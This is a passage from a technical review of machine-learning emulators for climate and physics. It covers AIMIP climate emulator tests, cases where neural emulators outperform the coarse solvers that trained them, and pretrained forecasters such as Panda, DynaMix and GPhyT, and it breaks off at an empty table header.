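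*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) compared ACE2 and NeuralGCM with physics-based models on regional trends from 1981 to 2014. The study ran each emulator 37 times and counted a trend as correct if ERA5's value fell within the middle 90% of the runs. Both emulators captured the rapid warming of the Arctic, helped by the sea ice and ocean temperatures they were given. Both also captured the warming of the tropical upper atmosphere, which physics-based models exaggerate. The results were weaker for smaller regions. Both emulators underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the south-western United States, and neither they nor the physics-based models reproduced the drying there, though ACE2 captured the drying in southern South America.

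Rucker and colleagues describe this as an in-distribution test, since both emulators had trained on much or all of the period. It is still informative, because the emulators had learned only to predict the weather over a few hours or days, which doesn't guarantee a correct trend over 34 years. ACE2 often did better than NeuralGCM, even though NeuralGCM's built-in equations might have given it an advantage. In AIMIP's warm runs, NeuralGCM did better, staying close to the physics-based model while ACE2's successor cooled the continents. Built-in physics may therefore help mostly outside the range of the training data, but one model of each kind is weak evidence, and the change in ACE2's inputs complicates the comparison.

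### Agreement between emulators

Climate scientists often run several models and treat the spread of results as a measure of uncertainty. Landsberg and colleagues checked whether this works for the AIMIP emulators by comparing them with five physics-based models. They measured how much monthly land temperatures varied between runs of the same model and between different models. They left cBottle and MD-1.5 out of the main comparison because these two varied far too little from run to run.

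The other five emulators agreed closely. The variance between models was 0.73 K² for the emulators and 2.18 K² for the physics-based models. The variance between runs of one model was 2.37 K² for the emulators and 2.84 K² for the physics-based models. The small spread between emulators is not strong evidence that they are right, because they were all trained on the same data. Landsberg and colleagues suggest that this shared training, especially the shared seasonal cycle, accounts for much of the agreement.

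With the oceans 2 °C warmer, the spread between emulators roughly doubled to 1.42 K². This probably understates the disagreement, because Landsberg and colleagues subtracted each model's average before measuring the spread and left out two of the three models that cooled the land.

ACE2.1-ERA5 also behaved oddly in that the variance between its five runs, which differed only in their starting weather, rose from 2.15 to 3.93 K². The variance of its water vapour doubled, while NeuralGCM-HRD's rose by 37% and those of the ArchesWeather models by about 16%. Warmer air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree, so if all the fluctuations grew in proportion, their variance would rise by about 30% for 2 °C of warming. NeuralGCM-HRD is again the closest to this rough physical estimate.

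Compared with ERA5, the physics-based models varied too much and the emulators too little, and the physics-based models' error was larger. One physics-based model, MIROC6, was also 2.8 °C too warm over land on average. But the emulators' error is more dangerous for someone planning for extreme heat. The hottest 1% of months, relative to normal, were over 1 °C hotter in the physics-based models than in the emulators.

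### Seasons as a substitute for a warmer climate

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues criticise tests that warm the oceans uniformly as physically unrealistic. Such tests are convenient, but real warming is uneven. They propose testing emulators on seasons instead, which provide large, natural changes in existing data.

They first checked that the climate had changed by comparing ERA5's monthly temperature, rainfall, water vapour and 500 hPa height in 1979–1988 with the same variables in four later periods. The evidence for a difference grew steadily stronger towards the present. They then asked whether networks that do well on an unfamiliar season also do well on an unfamiliar decade. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall from the other three variables, once on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and once on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. In three of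 four regions, the networks that did better on the warmer season also tended to do better on the later period.

This supports using seasons as an easy first test, but it does not support a strong conclusion about much warmer climates. The comparison used raw errors, and a network that is better at predicting rain overall will have smaller errors in both tests. The change from the 1980s to the 2020s is also small compared with a warming of 4 °C.

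Their main experiment, with 336 networks, is better evidence because it accounted for how hard each season is to predict. The networks' errors tended to rise with the energy distance from the training data, so one might expect emulators to get gradually worse as the climate warms.

The AIMIP results suggest that a climate's distance from the training data is not enough to predict whether an emulator will fail. In temperature alone, summer in the middle latitudes is much further from winter than a world with oceans 4 °C warmer is from today's. Emulators simulate summers without difficulty because summers are in their training data, but in the warmer world some of them get the sign of the warming wrong over land. A sea temperature that appears in the training data for July may have no precedent at that latitude in January, under a winter sun. When a network is tested on an unseen season, warmth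 and stronger sunlight come together, whereas greenhouse warming brings the warmth without the stronger sunlight.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also report a partial remedy, which is to split an emulator into physically motivated parts. This substantially improved accuracy on unfamiliar seasons but modestly reduced it on familiar ones. The rationale is that a new climate may combine familiar components in new ways. The cosmology emulator succeeded with isolated pairs of waves for the same reason.

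### Future climates in the training data

ERA5 contains no data on the climate of 2080, but many climate emulators are trained instead on physics-based simulations, which often include future scenarios. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* calls this problem data contamination. If an emulator is trained on a simulation with very high emissions and tested on a scenario with moderate ones, its training data already contain a hotter future than the one it has to predict. It only has to interpolate, even though the test looks like a prediction of an unknown future.

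To avoid this, the study trained three networks only on simulations of 1850–2014. The networks turn emissions and greenhouse gas concentrations directly into monthly temperature and rainfall, without simulating the weather step by step. The study then tested them on 2015–2023 and on two scenarios running to 2100, one with deep cuts in emissions and one with very high emissions. ClimaX, a large network previously trained on many climate simulations, had the lowest errors. It was also more sensitive to the change in scenario than two simpler networks. Its rainfall error rose by up to 8.44% with very high emissions, while temperature errors changed less.

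An 8% increase in error at the end of the century is weak evidence of robustness, because all three networks were inaccurate even for the historical period. Their errors for that period were between 0.8 and 1.1, on a scale where the best emulators reach 0.2 to 0.3. A network that has learned little about the climate can't lose much accuracy when the climate changes. The researchers acknowledge the high errors as a primary limitation and attribute them partly to using standard training settings for every network.

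The design also did not remove contamination completely. ClimaX's earlier training used historical simulations from the same family of physics-based models that supplied the test scenarios, so it had already been exposed to those models' behavior. The argument about contamination is still sound and applies to any claim that an emulator extrapolates to a future scenario after training on others. Measuring how much contamination inflated earlier results would require training the same network with and without the future scenarios and comparing the two.

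AIMIP largely avoids the problem by allowing training only on ERA5 data up to 2014. The exception is DLESyM, whose developers submitted an existing version trained on data up to June 2016. Its training data therefore included a year and a half of the ten-year test period, though this can't explain its good response to oceans 4 °C warmer.

### Persistence, correlation and artificial oceans

In *AI and climate modeling update*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026) finds the emulators' unreliable response to warmer oceans unsurprising. In his view, they learn correlations rather than physics, and their predictions depend on those correlations continuing. His main example is persistence. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so an emulator learns to keep conditions roughly the same. If the ocean suddenly becomes warmer, the emulator stays near the old state, whereas a physics-based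 model would warm up.

Persistence and correlation make different predictions, and the experiments in this area can help to separate them. Take the temperature $T$ of the air over a sea with temperature $S$, and suppose that at each step the air moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards the sea:

$$T_{n+1} = T_n + a\,(S - T_n)$$

An emulator that overestimates persistence has too small an $a$. It warms too slowly, but it still ends at $S$. Even if $a$ were only 0.001 per six-hour step, less than 1% of the gap would remain after four years, and the AIMIP runs lasted 46. Slowness therefore can't account for the wrong long-term averages. An emulator would need something that also pulls it back towards the average temperature $C$ in its training data:

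$$T_{n+1} = T_n + a\,(S - T_n) + b\,(C - T_n)$$

The air temperature then settles at $(aS+bC)/(a+b)$. If $a=b$, warming the ocean by 4 °C would warm the air by only 2 °C. In the training data $S$ is usually close to $C$, so the extra term adds little to the loss. This could explain why some models warmed too little over the ocean, but not why they cooled the land.

cBottle is an even clearer problem for the persistence explanation. It generates each snapshot of the atmosphere from the ocean temperatures and a few other inputs, without using the previous snapshot, so it has no earlier state to preserve. It cooled the continents all the same.

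The patch experiments also count against a simple form of the argument. ACE2 responded to a warm patch of sea with roughly the right pattern, including effects on clouds thousands of kilometres away. ACE-EAM is stronger evidence, because in its training data the ocean temperature at each place depended only on the date. A network that had learned only correlations could have treated everything as an effect of the season and made no use of the ocean temperature. ACE-EAM responded sensibly to most patches, so it had evidently learned something about how the sea affects the air. It may have learned this from the variety of places in the training data, since a warmed patch may resemble ordinary sea closer to the equator.

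Schmidt's broader point about correlation fits the evidence better. In the real record, different parts of the ocean warm and cool at different times, which gives an emulator many chances to learn their separate effects. The whole ocean has warmed together only slowly, by roughly half a degree over AIMIP's training period. The data therefore contain little information about uniform warming, though much about patches, just as a single repeated wave could not determine all the weights on the heated rod. One would expect such data to produce ACE2's good map and bad total. The comparison is not controlled, however, because the patch experiments used ACE2 with carbon dioxide as an input, and the AIMIP runs used ACE2.1-ERA5 without it.

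As a remedy, Schmidt describes training emulators on complex, nearly random patterns of ocean temperature. These patterns could never occur in a real ocean, but they would remove the correlations between the temperature in one place, the temperature elsewhere and the date. An emulator would then do badly unless it learned how each part of the ocean affects the atmosphere. Schmidt reports this tentatively, based on results presented at a workshop in late 2026, many of which are unpublished.

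If his diagnosis is right, training on artificial ocean temperatures would address the cause directly. ERA5 doesn't contain such data, so researchers would have to generate it with physics-based models, and the emulator would inherit those models' errors, including their exaggerated warming of the tropical upper atmosphere. The artificial patterns would also need to include changes in the average temperature of the whole ocean. Otherwise the emulator would learn the effects of many more patches of ocean but would still have to add them up correctly.

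## Emulators more accurate than the solver that trained them

In *Neural Emulator Superiority* (2025), Koehler and Thuerey trained emulators only on the output of a coarse solver, a program that steps an equation forward with little computation but low accuracy. When they compared both with a more accurate reference, the emulator was sometimes closer than the solver. This contradicts the usual assumption, described on the paper's project page, that an emulator's error is at least as large as that of its training data. The emulators were trained only to copy the coarse solver, so being more accurate than it was a task they were not trained on.

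### The superiority ratio

The same equation can have many solvers. A cheap one may use fewer grid points or a cruder approximation, or stop an iterative calculation before it has converged. If $P$ is the coarse solver, $f$ the emulator trained on it and $\tilde P$ the accurate reference, the superiority ratio after $t$ steps is

$$\xi^{[t]}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[d\big(f^t(u_0),\,\tilde P^t(u_0)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[d\big(P^t(u_0),\,\tilde P^t(u_0)\big)\right]}$$

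where $u_0$ is a starting state, $d$ measures the difference between two states, and the average is over the starting states in the test. A ratio of 0.8 means that the emulator's error is 20% smaller than the solver's.

A perfect copy of the solver would always have a ratio of 1. Real emulators differ from their solver, and some of the differences make them more accurate. Koehler and Thuerey distinguish two ways this can happen. In state-space superiority, the emulator is more accurate than the solver on states unlike those in training, and the advantage is visible after one step. In autoregressive superiority, the emulator is no more accurate on the first step but accumulates error more slowly over a rollout, even when it starts from states like those in training.

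### A worked case with diffusion

The temperature along a rod can be written as a sum of waves of different lengths. In one time step, a linear rule multiplies the height of each wave by a fixed factor that depends on its wavelength, so one can compare solvers wavelength by wavelength. For a wave that is $\lambda$ grid points long, let $s=1-\cos(2\pi/\lambda)$, which is close to 0 for long waves and reaches 2 for the shortest wave the grid can hold. The factors are

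$$\text{exact: } e^{-\gamma(2\pi/\lambda)^2/2},\qquad \text{coarse solver: } \frac{1}{1+\gamma s},\qquad \text{emulator: } 1-\theta s$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount of diffusion per step and $\theta$ is the emulator's single adjustable number. The coarse solver is implicit, meaning that it works out each point's change from its neighbours' new temperatures and so has to solve for all points together. The emulator has the simpler explicit form, which uses only old temperatures. With $\theta=\gamma=0.5$, it would be the true rule for the heated rod.

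Suppose the training data contain waves of only one length, with $s=s_0$. Training then makes the emulator's factor equal to the solver's at that wavelength, which gives

$$\theta=\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma s_0}$$

*From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (Köhler, 2026), the dissertation of the paper's first author, illustrates this with $\gamma=0.5$ and a training wave about 6.7 grid points long, which gives $\theta=0.415$. The table shows the heights of various waves after one step, each starting from a height of 1.

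| Wavelength in grid points | Exact | Coarse solver | Emulator | Superiority ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.921 | 2.2 |
| 6.7 (training) | 0.801 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.674 | 0.743 | 0.714 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.540 | 0.667 | 0.585 | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 0.206 | 0.525 | 0.250 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.500 | 0.171 | 0.21 |

The emulator is more accurate than the coarse solver on every wave shorter than the training wave and less accurate on every longer one. The coarse solver always damps waves too little, so its factor is too high. Plotted against $s$, that factor is a curve that flattens out, while the emulator's is a straight line that crosses the curve at the training wavelength. The line is above the curve for longer waves, which puts it further from the true factor, and below the curve for shorter waves, which puts it closer.

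Each further step multiplies the wave's height by the same factor. For the wave of 4 grid points, the ratio improves from 0.36 after one step to 0.27 after five. For the wave of 10 grid points, it stays above 2. If the rod starts with both waves at equal height, the emulator is more accurate than the solver for the first six steps, as the ratio rises from 0.38 to 0.86, and less accurate from the seventh. By then the short wave has nearly died out, leaving the long wave, which the solver predicts more accurately. At the training wavelength the emulator and solver have identical factors, so the ratio stays at 1 for a rollout of any length.

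The emulator's advantage in this example comes from two opposite errors that partly cancel. The explicit rule with the correct $\gamma$ damps short waves too much, the implicit solver damps them too little, and the emulator, an explicit rule fitted to implicit data, falls in between. The emulator is more accurate than the solver that supplied its data, but for waves of 4 grid points or longer it is less accurate than that explicit rule, which needs no training.

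### Which wavelengths favour the emulator

Koehler and Thuerey found the same result for advection, in which a wind carries a pattern along without changing its shape. Their coarse solvers, upwind schemes, gradually flatten the pattern. An emulator with two weights, trained on an implicit upwind scheme, was again better than that scheme at waves shorter than the training wave. Its advantage in wave height faded over long rollouts, and faded sooner when the wind carried the pattern further in each step. The emulator had almost no advantage over the explicit upwind scheme, which is more accurate for most wavelengths, in conditions where that scheme is stable. An emulator trained on the explicit scheme reproduced it, because the two had the same form.

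The direction reverses for the Poisson equation, which describes steady states such as the electric potential around fixed charges. The coarse solver is an iterative method stopped early, and such methods converge quickly for short waves but slowly for long ones. After ten iterations, the solver reaches only about 8% of the correct height of a wave 50 grid points long. An emulator trained on the same solver's output for a wave 10 grid points long reaches about 88%, because it learns a single correction factor at a wavelength where the solver has nearly converged and applies it at every wavelength. In all three equations, the emulator is more accurate than the solver where the solver's errors are larger than they were in the training data.

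More varied training data can therefore remove the advantage. When tested on a wave that fits five times across the domain, the linear advection emulator had a ratio of 0.57 after training only on the wave that fits once. The ratio rose to 0.72 after training on the first four waves, 1.00 after the first seven and 2.30 after the first twenty. An emulator with two weights can't match the solver at every wavelength, and training on shorter waves shifts the weights towards reproducing the solver's errors there, which are its largest. Varied data helped in the experiments with storms and universes because the data were treated as correct, but here the data contain the solver's errors.

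### Neural networks on the advection equation

A formula with one or two parameters has little in common with a neural network, so Koehler and Thuerey repeated the advection test with several standard network architectures of about 30,000 parameters each. They trained the networks on 300 pairs of states, one step apart, on a line of 100 grid points. Each starting state was a single wave as long as the line. They then compared 50-step rollouts with the exact solution and repeated everything with 12 random seeds.

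When the test waves were of the same kind as the training waves, nearly every architecture became more accurate than its training solver after a few steps. This happened even when the training solver was the explicit upwind scheme, for which the linear theory predicts no advantage. Koehler and Thuerey conclude that the networks learned dynamics in which errors accumulate more favourably, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

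One possible explanation, which has little to do with physics, is that the networks are slightly biased towards the wave heights in their training data. The implicit scheme in this test removes about 2.3% of the wave's height per step, so less than a third is left after 50 steps, while the true wave keeps its full height. The networks were trained only on the first step, so their training data may have included few waves that had already shrunk a lot. A network with this bias would lose height more slowly than the solver and end up closer to the truth. Training on waves of many different heights would test this explanation, as would an equation in which the true wave shrinks faster than the solver's.

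In another test, the starting states also contained shorter waves, with up to five wavelengths across the line. Only a plain convolutional network, which computes each new value from nearby points, generalised as well as the linear emulator. Fourier neural operators and transformers, in which every point can influence every other, generalised only to a limited extent.

Koehler and Thuerey also varied how many neighbouring grid points a convolutional network used for each prediction. A network using 4 points in each direction reached a ratio of 0.73 after ten steps, compared with 0.82 for one using 11. A network using only 1 point could not learn the motion, since the wind moves the pattern 3 points per step, and its ratio was 3.6. A Fourier neural operator did best with two active wave components (0.59) and less well with twelve (0.88). Koehler and Thuerey argue that a network needs enough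 capacity to represent the physics but too little to also copy the solver's errors. They present these results as variations on the test with shorter waves, but all the successful networks had a ratio of 1.00 at the first step. By the paper's definitions, this indicates slower error accumulation rather than better generalisation to unfamiliar states.

### Shocks in the Burgers equation

The nonlinear test used the Burgers equation,

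$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}=\nu\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial x^2}$$

in which $u$ is a velocity that carries itself along, so that fast regions catch up with slow ones and form steep fronts called shocks. An implicit solver has a circular problem here, because the new velocities depend on how fast the fluid moves during the step, which depends on the new velocities. The usual remedy is Picard iteration, which guesses the velocities, solves the resulting linear equations, and repeats with the improved guess until the answer stops changing. The coarse solver did this only once per step and therefore moved the shocks at the wrong speed. The reference repeated it until it converged.

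The networks trained on 500 pairs of smooth states from the start of the simulations, before shocks had formed. The coarse solver's error is largest when a shock forms, so the training data did not include its largest errors. The table gives the median superiority ratio over 30 random seeds.

| Architecture | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 7 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated residual network | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
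| Convolutional network | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| U-Net | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Fourier neural operator | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 1.68 |

The dilated residual network, a convolutional design whose filters skip points to reach further, had the largest advantage, with about a third less error than the solver that trained it. Its advantage and that of the plain convolutional network lasted through all ten steps. The U-Net lost its advantage at step 7 and the Fourier neural operator at step 8. The transformer, which treats the grid points as a sequence and has no built-in preference for nearby points or for waves, never had an advantage. Köhler later wrote that autoregressive superiority appeared in all the architectures tested, which may be true for advection but is not true here.

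These are moderate improvements over a poor solver, and they disappear as the solver improves. When the training solver used two Picard iterations per step, the U-Net's ratio fell only to 0.97 before rising again. With three iterations it was never below 1, and with four it reached 1.84 by the eighth step. The ratio is probably higher with more iterations because the solver's error shrinks while the network always has some error of its own, not because better training data made the U-Net worse. Köhler reports that the emulators in his experiments typically reach an accuracy of about 1%, and 0.1% at best, whereas a solver can converge to the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

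The reference solution also used the same 60 grid points and first-order upwind scheme as the coarse solver, and differed only in running more Picard iterations. The results therefore show that the networks came closer to the converged version of a fairly crude scheme. They may also have come closer to the true solution of the Burgers equation, but this test doesn't establish that. The advection tests don't have this problem because they used an exact solution.

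### Consequences for evaluation

Researchers often test an emulator on new output from the solver that produced its training data. The solver then has no error by definition, so an emulator can at best equal it, and any improvement on the solver counts as an error. In the diffusion example, the emulator reduces a wave 4 grid points long to 0.585 of its height. Compared with the training solver's 0.667, this is an error of 0.081, while a perfect copy of the solver would have an error of zero. Compared with the exact value of 0.540, the emulator is more accurate, with an error of 0.046 against the copy's 0.127.

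Köhler recommends that benchmarks specify separately which solver supplies the training data, which serves as the reference, and which the emulator has to beat. Many published benchmarks use one fixed dataset for all three roles and don't give access to the solver that produced it. Similarly, the cosmology emulator D3M's error is measured against FastPM, the approximate simulator that trained it. Some of that difference could in principle be an improvement, although nothing suggests that it is. Even when the ratio of emulator error to training-solver error is below 1, it may mean only that the solver was a weak baseline.

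The finding could also reduce the computation needed to produce training data. Köhler suggests that it may be wasteful to generate all the data with a highly accurate solver if emulators can't make use of accuracy beyond about 1% and can sometimes correct a solver's errors. But anyone who relies on such corrections still needs an accurate reference for at least some cases, because they can't tell from the coarse data alone whether the emulator's departures from it are improvements.

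### Limits of the result

An emulator can outperform the solver that trained it only if the solver has substantial, systematic errors and the emulator's form doesn't reproduce them. In the linear theory, those errors must also be larger in the test states than in the training data. Koehler and Thuerey do not claim that these conditions are common, and all their experiments concern a single quantity on a line with its ends joined. They also cite Mohan and colleagues (2024), whose networks learned the errors in their simulation data and generalised poorly as a result. The findings are compatible, since a network flexible enough to copy the errors gains nothing from its form. The dissertation explains the theory more fully, but it is by the same researcher and is not an independent replication.

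All the physics in the emulators came from their training data or their design. In the diffusion example, the researchers supplied the form of the rule, and training only set its strength. If the coarse solver had used the wrong value for how well the rod conducts heat, the emulator would have learned the wrong strength, and no choice of training wavelength would have revealed the error. The theory covers numerical errors, which arise from solving the right equation inaccurately. The results don't suggest that an emulator would also correct errors in the equation itself.

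## Pretrained emulators applied to new equations and materials

Each emulator in the earlier tests learned a single set of laws. The same starting state can lead to a different future under a new equation, so an emulator's input has to include some information about which equation applies.

Pretrained emulators get this information from a short record of the new system. Researchers first pretrain one network on many systems. They then give it several states of an unfamiliar system, and it predicts the states that follow without further training. The supplied states are called the context, and the method is called in-context prediction. The idea comes from language models, which can learn a task from examples in a prompt.

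### How a few states can identify an equation

Suppose a quantity changes by the same factor at every step, so that $x_{n+1}=a\,x_n$, and $a$ differs between systems. Two successive values reveal $a$, and one formula then predicts every such system:

$$x_{n+1}=\frac{x_n^2}{x_{n-1}}$$

An emulator that learned this formula from systems with $a$ between 0.5 and 0.9 would also be exact for a new equation with $a=1.2$.

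A cup of tea in a room at 20 °C cools from 80 °C to 50 °C and then 35 °C. Its temperature follows $x_{n+1}=0.5\,x_n+10$, so the next value is 27.5 °C, but the formula gives 24.5 °C. The three readings are enough to work out both constants. Training only on systems without the added constant would not have required an emulator to learn how to do this.

An "unseen equation" may belong to a family the network was trained on or to a new one, and success within a trained family is weak evidence that the network will succeed on a new one.

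### Panda and its 20,000 chaotic systems

Lai and colleagues generated Panda's training data from 129 published chaotic systems, including Lorenz's convection model and the double pendulum. They picked pairs of systems, slightly altered the constants, and coupled them so that one drives the other:

$$\dot{x}=f_a(x),\qquad \dot{y}=\kappa_b f_b(y)+\kappa_a f_a(x)$$

Here $f_a$ and $f_b$ are the two original rules, and the constants $\kappa_a$ and $\kappa_b$ bring them to a similar scale. The researchers kept only the combinations that were still chaotic, about 20,000. For the main test, they set aside 20 of the 129 original systems and all their descendants, which gave about 9,300 test systems.

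Panda receives 512 time points and predicts the next 128. Longer forecasts use rollouts. A typical system goes through about five cycles in 512 points, so the context contains a fair amount of its behaviour. The main baseline was Chronos, a general time-series forecaster, used both in its original form and after further training on Panda's chaotic systems. The table gives median errors. The percentage error divides each miss by the combined size of the predicted and true values.

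| Model | Percentage error, 128 points | Percentage error, 512 points | Mean absolute error, 128 points | Mean absolute error, 512 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 27.6% | 46.3% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Chronos, further trained on the chaotic systems | 30.3% | 48.8% | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Chronos, original (a larger version) | 36.0% | 53.5% | 0.61 | 1.07 |

Panda was the most accurate, but much of its advantage came from its training data rather than its design. This is clearer in the larger versions. Further training on the chaotic systems reduced a mid-sized Chronos's percentage error over 128 points from 38.2% to 27.0%, close to the 26.2% of a similarly sized Panda. In mean absolute error, the same training closed only about half of the gap between the two models.

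The variety of the data also mattered. Lai and colleagues trained eight versions of Panda on the same total number of time points, with datasets ranging from 156 systems with 128 starting states each to all 20,000 systems with one each. Errors on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of systems grew.

It is harder to say how new the 9,300 test systems were. Lai and colleagues chose the 20 withheld systems at random, and the published collection contains groups of similar systems, such as variants of Lorenz's model. A withheld system may therefore have closely resembled one of the other 109. Withholding a whole group of similar systems would be a harder test.

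### From three variables to a flame front

More surprisingly, Panda also forecast solutions to partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space, although it had trained on only three variables at a time. Lai and colleagues tested it on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which Shokar and colleagues had used in their deletion experiments, and on a vortex street, the double row of eddies that forms behind a cylinder in a stream. Panda forecast both more accurately than the other pretrained models. It also predicted the merging of flame fronts, which the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation can represent. Lai and colleagues call this ability "emergent".

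To solve a partial differential equation, a computer replaces the continuous field with a finite set of numbers that change in time, 64 in this case. The result is a large system of the same general type as Panda's training systems, but the number of variables and the way they were linked were new. Panda treats its variables as an unordered set, so its design does not specify which points on the line are neighbours. It had to infer any such links from the context, without the built-in locality that made the emulator of the heated rod so successful.

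The forecasts were also short. The context and the forecast each had 512 steps, or 12.5 time units for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. That is probably about one Lyapunov time, whereas the emulator that Shokar and colleagues trained on this equation stayed close to the true solution for about five. For the vortex street, Lai and colleagues compressed each snapshot to 512 numbers and forecast those. Vortices leave a cylinder at nearly regular intervals, so much of the later flow repeats the earlier flow.

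Two of the baselines, the neural operators FNO (Fourier neural operator) and DeepONet, trained only on the 512 steps of context. They did worse than Panda, but Lai and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because these networks predict from a single state while Panda uses hundreds of states.

Panda may make predictions by combining similar moments from its context with general patterns of chaotic motion. This skill would carry over to new equations without requiring Panda to work them out. Its internal workings suggest that it does not step an equation forward. A network that did so would rely mostly on the latest states, but Panda draws heavily on distant parts of the context. Some of its internal maps also resemble the diagrams physicists use to mark when a system returns to an earlier state.

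Testing a version of Panda that forecasts each variable separately would help to decide this. If it did nearly as well on the flame front, Panda's success would owe little to the links between points. Forecasting over several Lyapunov times would also be a useful test, because continuing familiar-looking motion is no longer enough for an accurate forecast over that span.

### Long forecasts and DynaMix

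Lai and colleagues acknowledge that Panda's long forecasts settle towards the average. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found the same weakness in a model of a food chain whose populations can collapse. Panda was accurate for several cycles, both in the safe regime and in the one that leads to collapse, but could not reliably reproduce the long-term behaviour or detect the collapse.

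Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, designed their model DynaMix for long-term behaviour. It has only about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with Panda's 21 million, and it trained on 34 systems. DynaMix contains several small networks, called experts, and computes each new state as a weighted mixture of their predictions:

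$$z_{t+1}=\sum_j w_{j,t}\,z^{\,j}_{t+1}$$

Here $z^{\,j}_{t+1}$ is the prediction of expert $j$. The weights $w_{j,t}$ depend on the current state and on the parts of the context that resemble it.

Hemmer and Durstewitz tested DynaMix on 54 systems absent from its training, using forecasts of 10,000 steps. No forecast of a chaotic system can stay on the true path for that long, so they measured whether the forecasts visited the right states in the right proportions and contained the right mix of frequencies. DynaMix did better on both measures than every other pretrained model in the comparison, including Panda and Chronos. Over ten steps, it was about as accurate as the best of the other models.

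Chronos often failed by repeating its context, which is called context parroting. The Lorenz system has a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) of 0.87. DynaMix's forecasts had an exponent of 0.96, while Chronos's had an exponent of 0.02, which means they were almost periodic. A parroted forecast can look convincing for a few cycles, so a plausible-looking forecast is poor evidence that a model has captured a new system.

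Lai and colleagues found DynaMix much less accurate than Panda, with a percentage error of 47.1% over 128 points. The two studies are compatible because Lai and colleagues used a short context and scored mostly short forecasts, whereas Hemmer and Durstewitz used a context of 2,000 points and scored mainly long-term behaviour. Lai and colleagues note that DynaMix benefits from a longer context. When they discarded the first 1,536 points of very long forecasts and scored the rest, DynaMix reproduced the set of visited states far better than Panda did. Hemmer and Durstewitz point out that Panda's training data included variants of their test systems.

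DynaMix recombines what it has learned by making every forecast from a mixture of the same few experts. The mixture changes from state to state, so it can approximate many different rules. Although all its training systems had three variables, DynaMix reproduced the cycle of a two-variable system and handled a six-variable one. In the two-variable system, it also gave correct paths from starting states outside the range of its context. Göring and colleagues' theory implies that the context alone could not guarantee this, so the pretraining must have contributed.

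The variety of the training data again limited performance. DynaMix did worse when Hemmer and Durstewitz trained it only on relatives of Lorenz's model. The full version still struggles severely with tipping points and with systems whose statistics change over time, which its mostly stationary training data lacked. DynaMix also sorts systems into groups with similar dynamics, according to which experts it uses for them. Those groups would suit the harder test that Panda needs, in which researchers withhold a whole group from training.

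### A foundation model for flows

Some groups have trained similar models directly on simulated flows and call them physics foundation models. In *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*, Wiesner, Gray and colleagues (2025) trained GPhyT on seven sets of simulations, including flow past obstacles, shock waves, heat convection and mixtures of two fluids. GPhyT takes in four snapshots, estimates how fast each quantity is changing, and steps the flow forward. The researchers varied the time between snapshots and rescaled each set of simulations separately, so that the network had to infer the scales of time and space from the snapshots.

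They then tested GPhyT on flows with new boundary conditions and on two kinds of flow that they describe as entirely new physics: supersonic flow around an obstacle, and a turbulent radiative layer, in which hot and cold gas mix while losing heat as radiation. Across all these tests, GPhyT was the only model whose median error stayed below 1 for 24 steps, on a scale where predicting the average value everywhere scores 1.

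That standard is easy to meet, and the overall figure combines results on the new kinds of flow with those on the easier tests of new boundary conditions. From the start, errors were considerably higher on the new kinds of flow than on familiar ones. Wiesner and colleagues say that no model in their comparison could replace a numerical solver, even on familiar flows. Their stronger claim is that GPhyT's predictions were physically plausible, which they judged partly from pictures.

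Supersonic flow around an obstacle looks like a recombination of the training data, which contained obstacles in some simulations and shock waves in others. The radiative layer is a better candidate for new physics because none of the training sets included heat loss by radiation. But the training data did include shear and compressible gas, which are also part of the layer, so a model could predict much of the flow correctly without accounting for radiation. Simulating the same layer without radiation would test this. If GPhyT's forecast were equally close to the simulations with and without radiation, it would not have inferred the new process.

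*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026), a broader benchmark, tested five architectures on eight kinds of dynamics under 25 test conditions. It found their capability "highly conditional" on factors including the equation, forecast length, training data mixture and model size.

### Learning a correction from examples

Li, Zahr and colleagues (2026) reported a more controlled experiment in *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure*. Their network turns a coarse solution, which takes little compute to produce, into an accurate one, rather than solving the equations from scratch. The context consists of up to five demonstrations, each pairing a coarse solution with the accurate solution for the same starting state.

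The main test used the equation

$$u_t=q_2\,u_{xx}-q_1\,F(u)_x$$

in which a pulse $u$ travels around a loop (the subscripts denote derivatives with respect to time $t$ and position $x$). The constant $q_1$ sets its speed and $q_2$ the amount of smoothing. $F$ could be $u^2/2$, $u^3/3$, $\sin u$ or $u$, each with and without smoothing, which makes eight families. Li and colleagues call an equation with particular values of $q_1$ and $q_2$ an operator. They trained the network on 70 operators from each family and tested it on 30 others. With five demonstrations, its average error was 3.66%, compared with 39.33% for the coarse solutions.

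All eight families were in the training data, so the unseen operators had new constants within the training range but were not new kinds of equation. Training on seven families and testing on the eighth would show whether the network can handle a new kind of equation.

Li and colleagues tested constants, starting states and times outside the training range. The last column of the table shows the network's error divided by the coarse solution's error, which roughly adjusts for the difficulty of each test.

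| What varied | Training range | Test range | Coarse solution's error | Network's error | Share of error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
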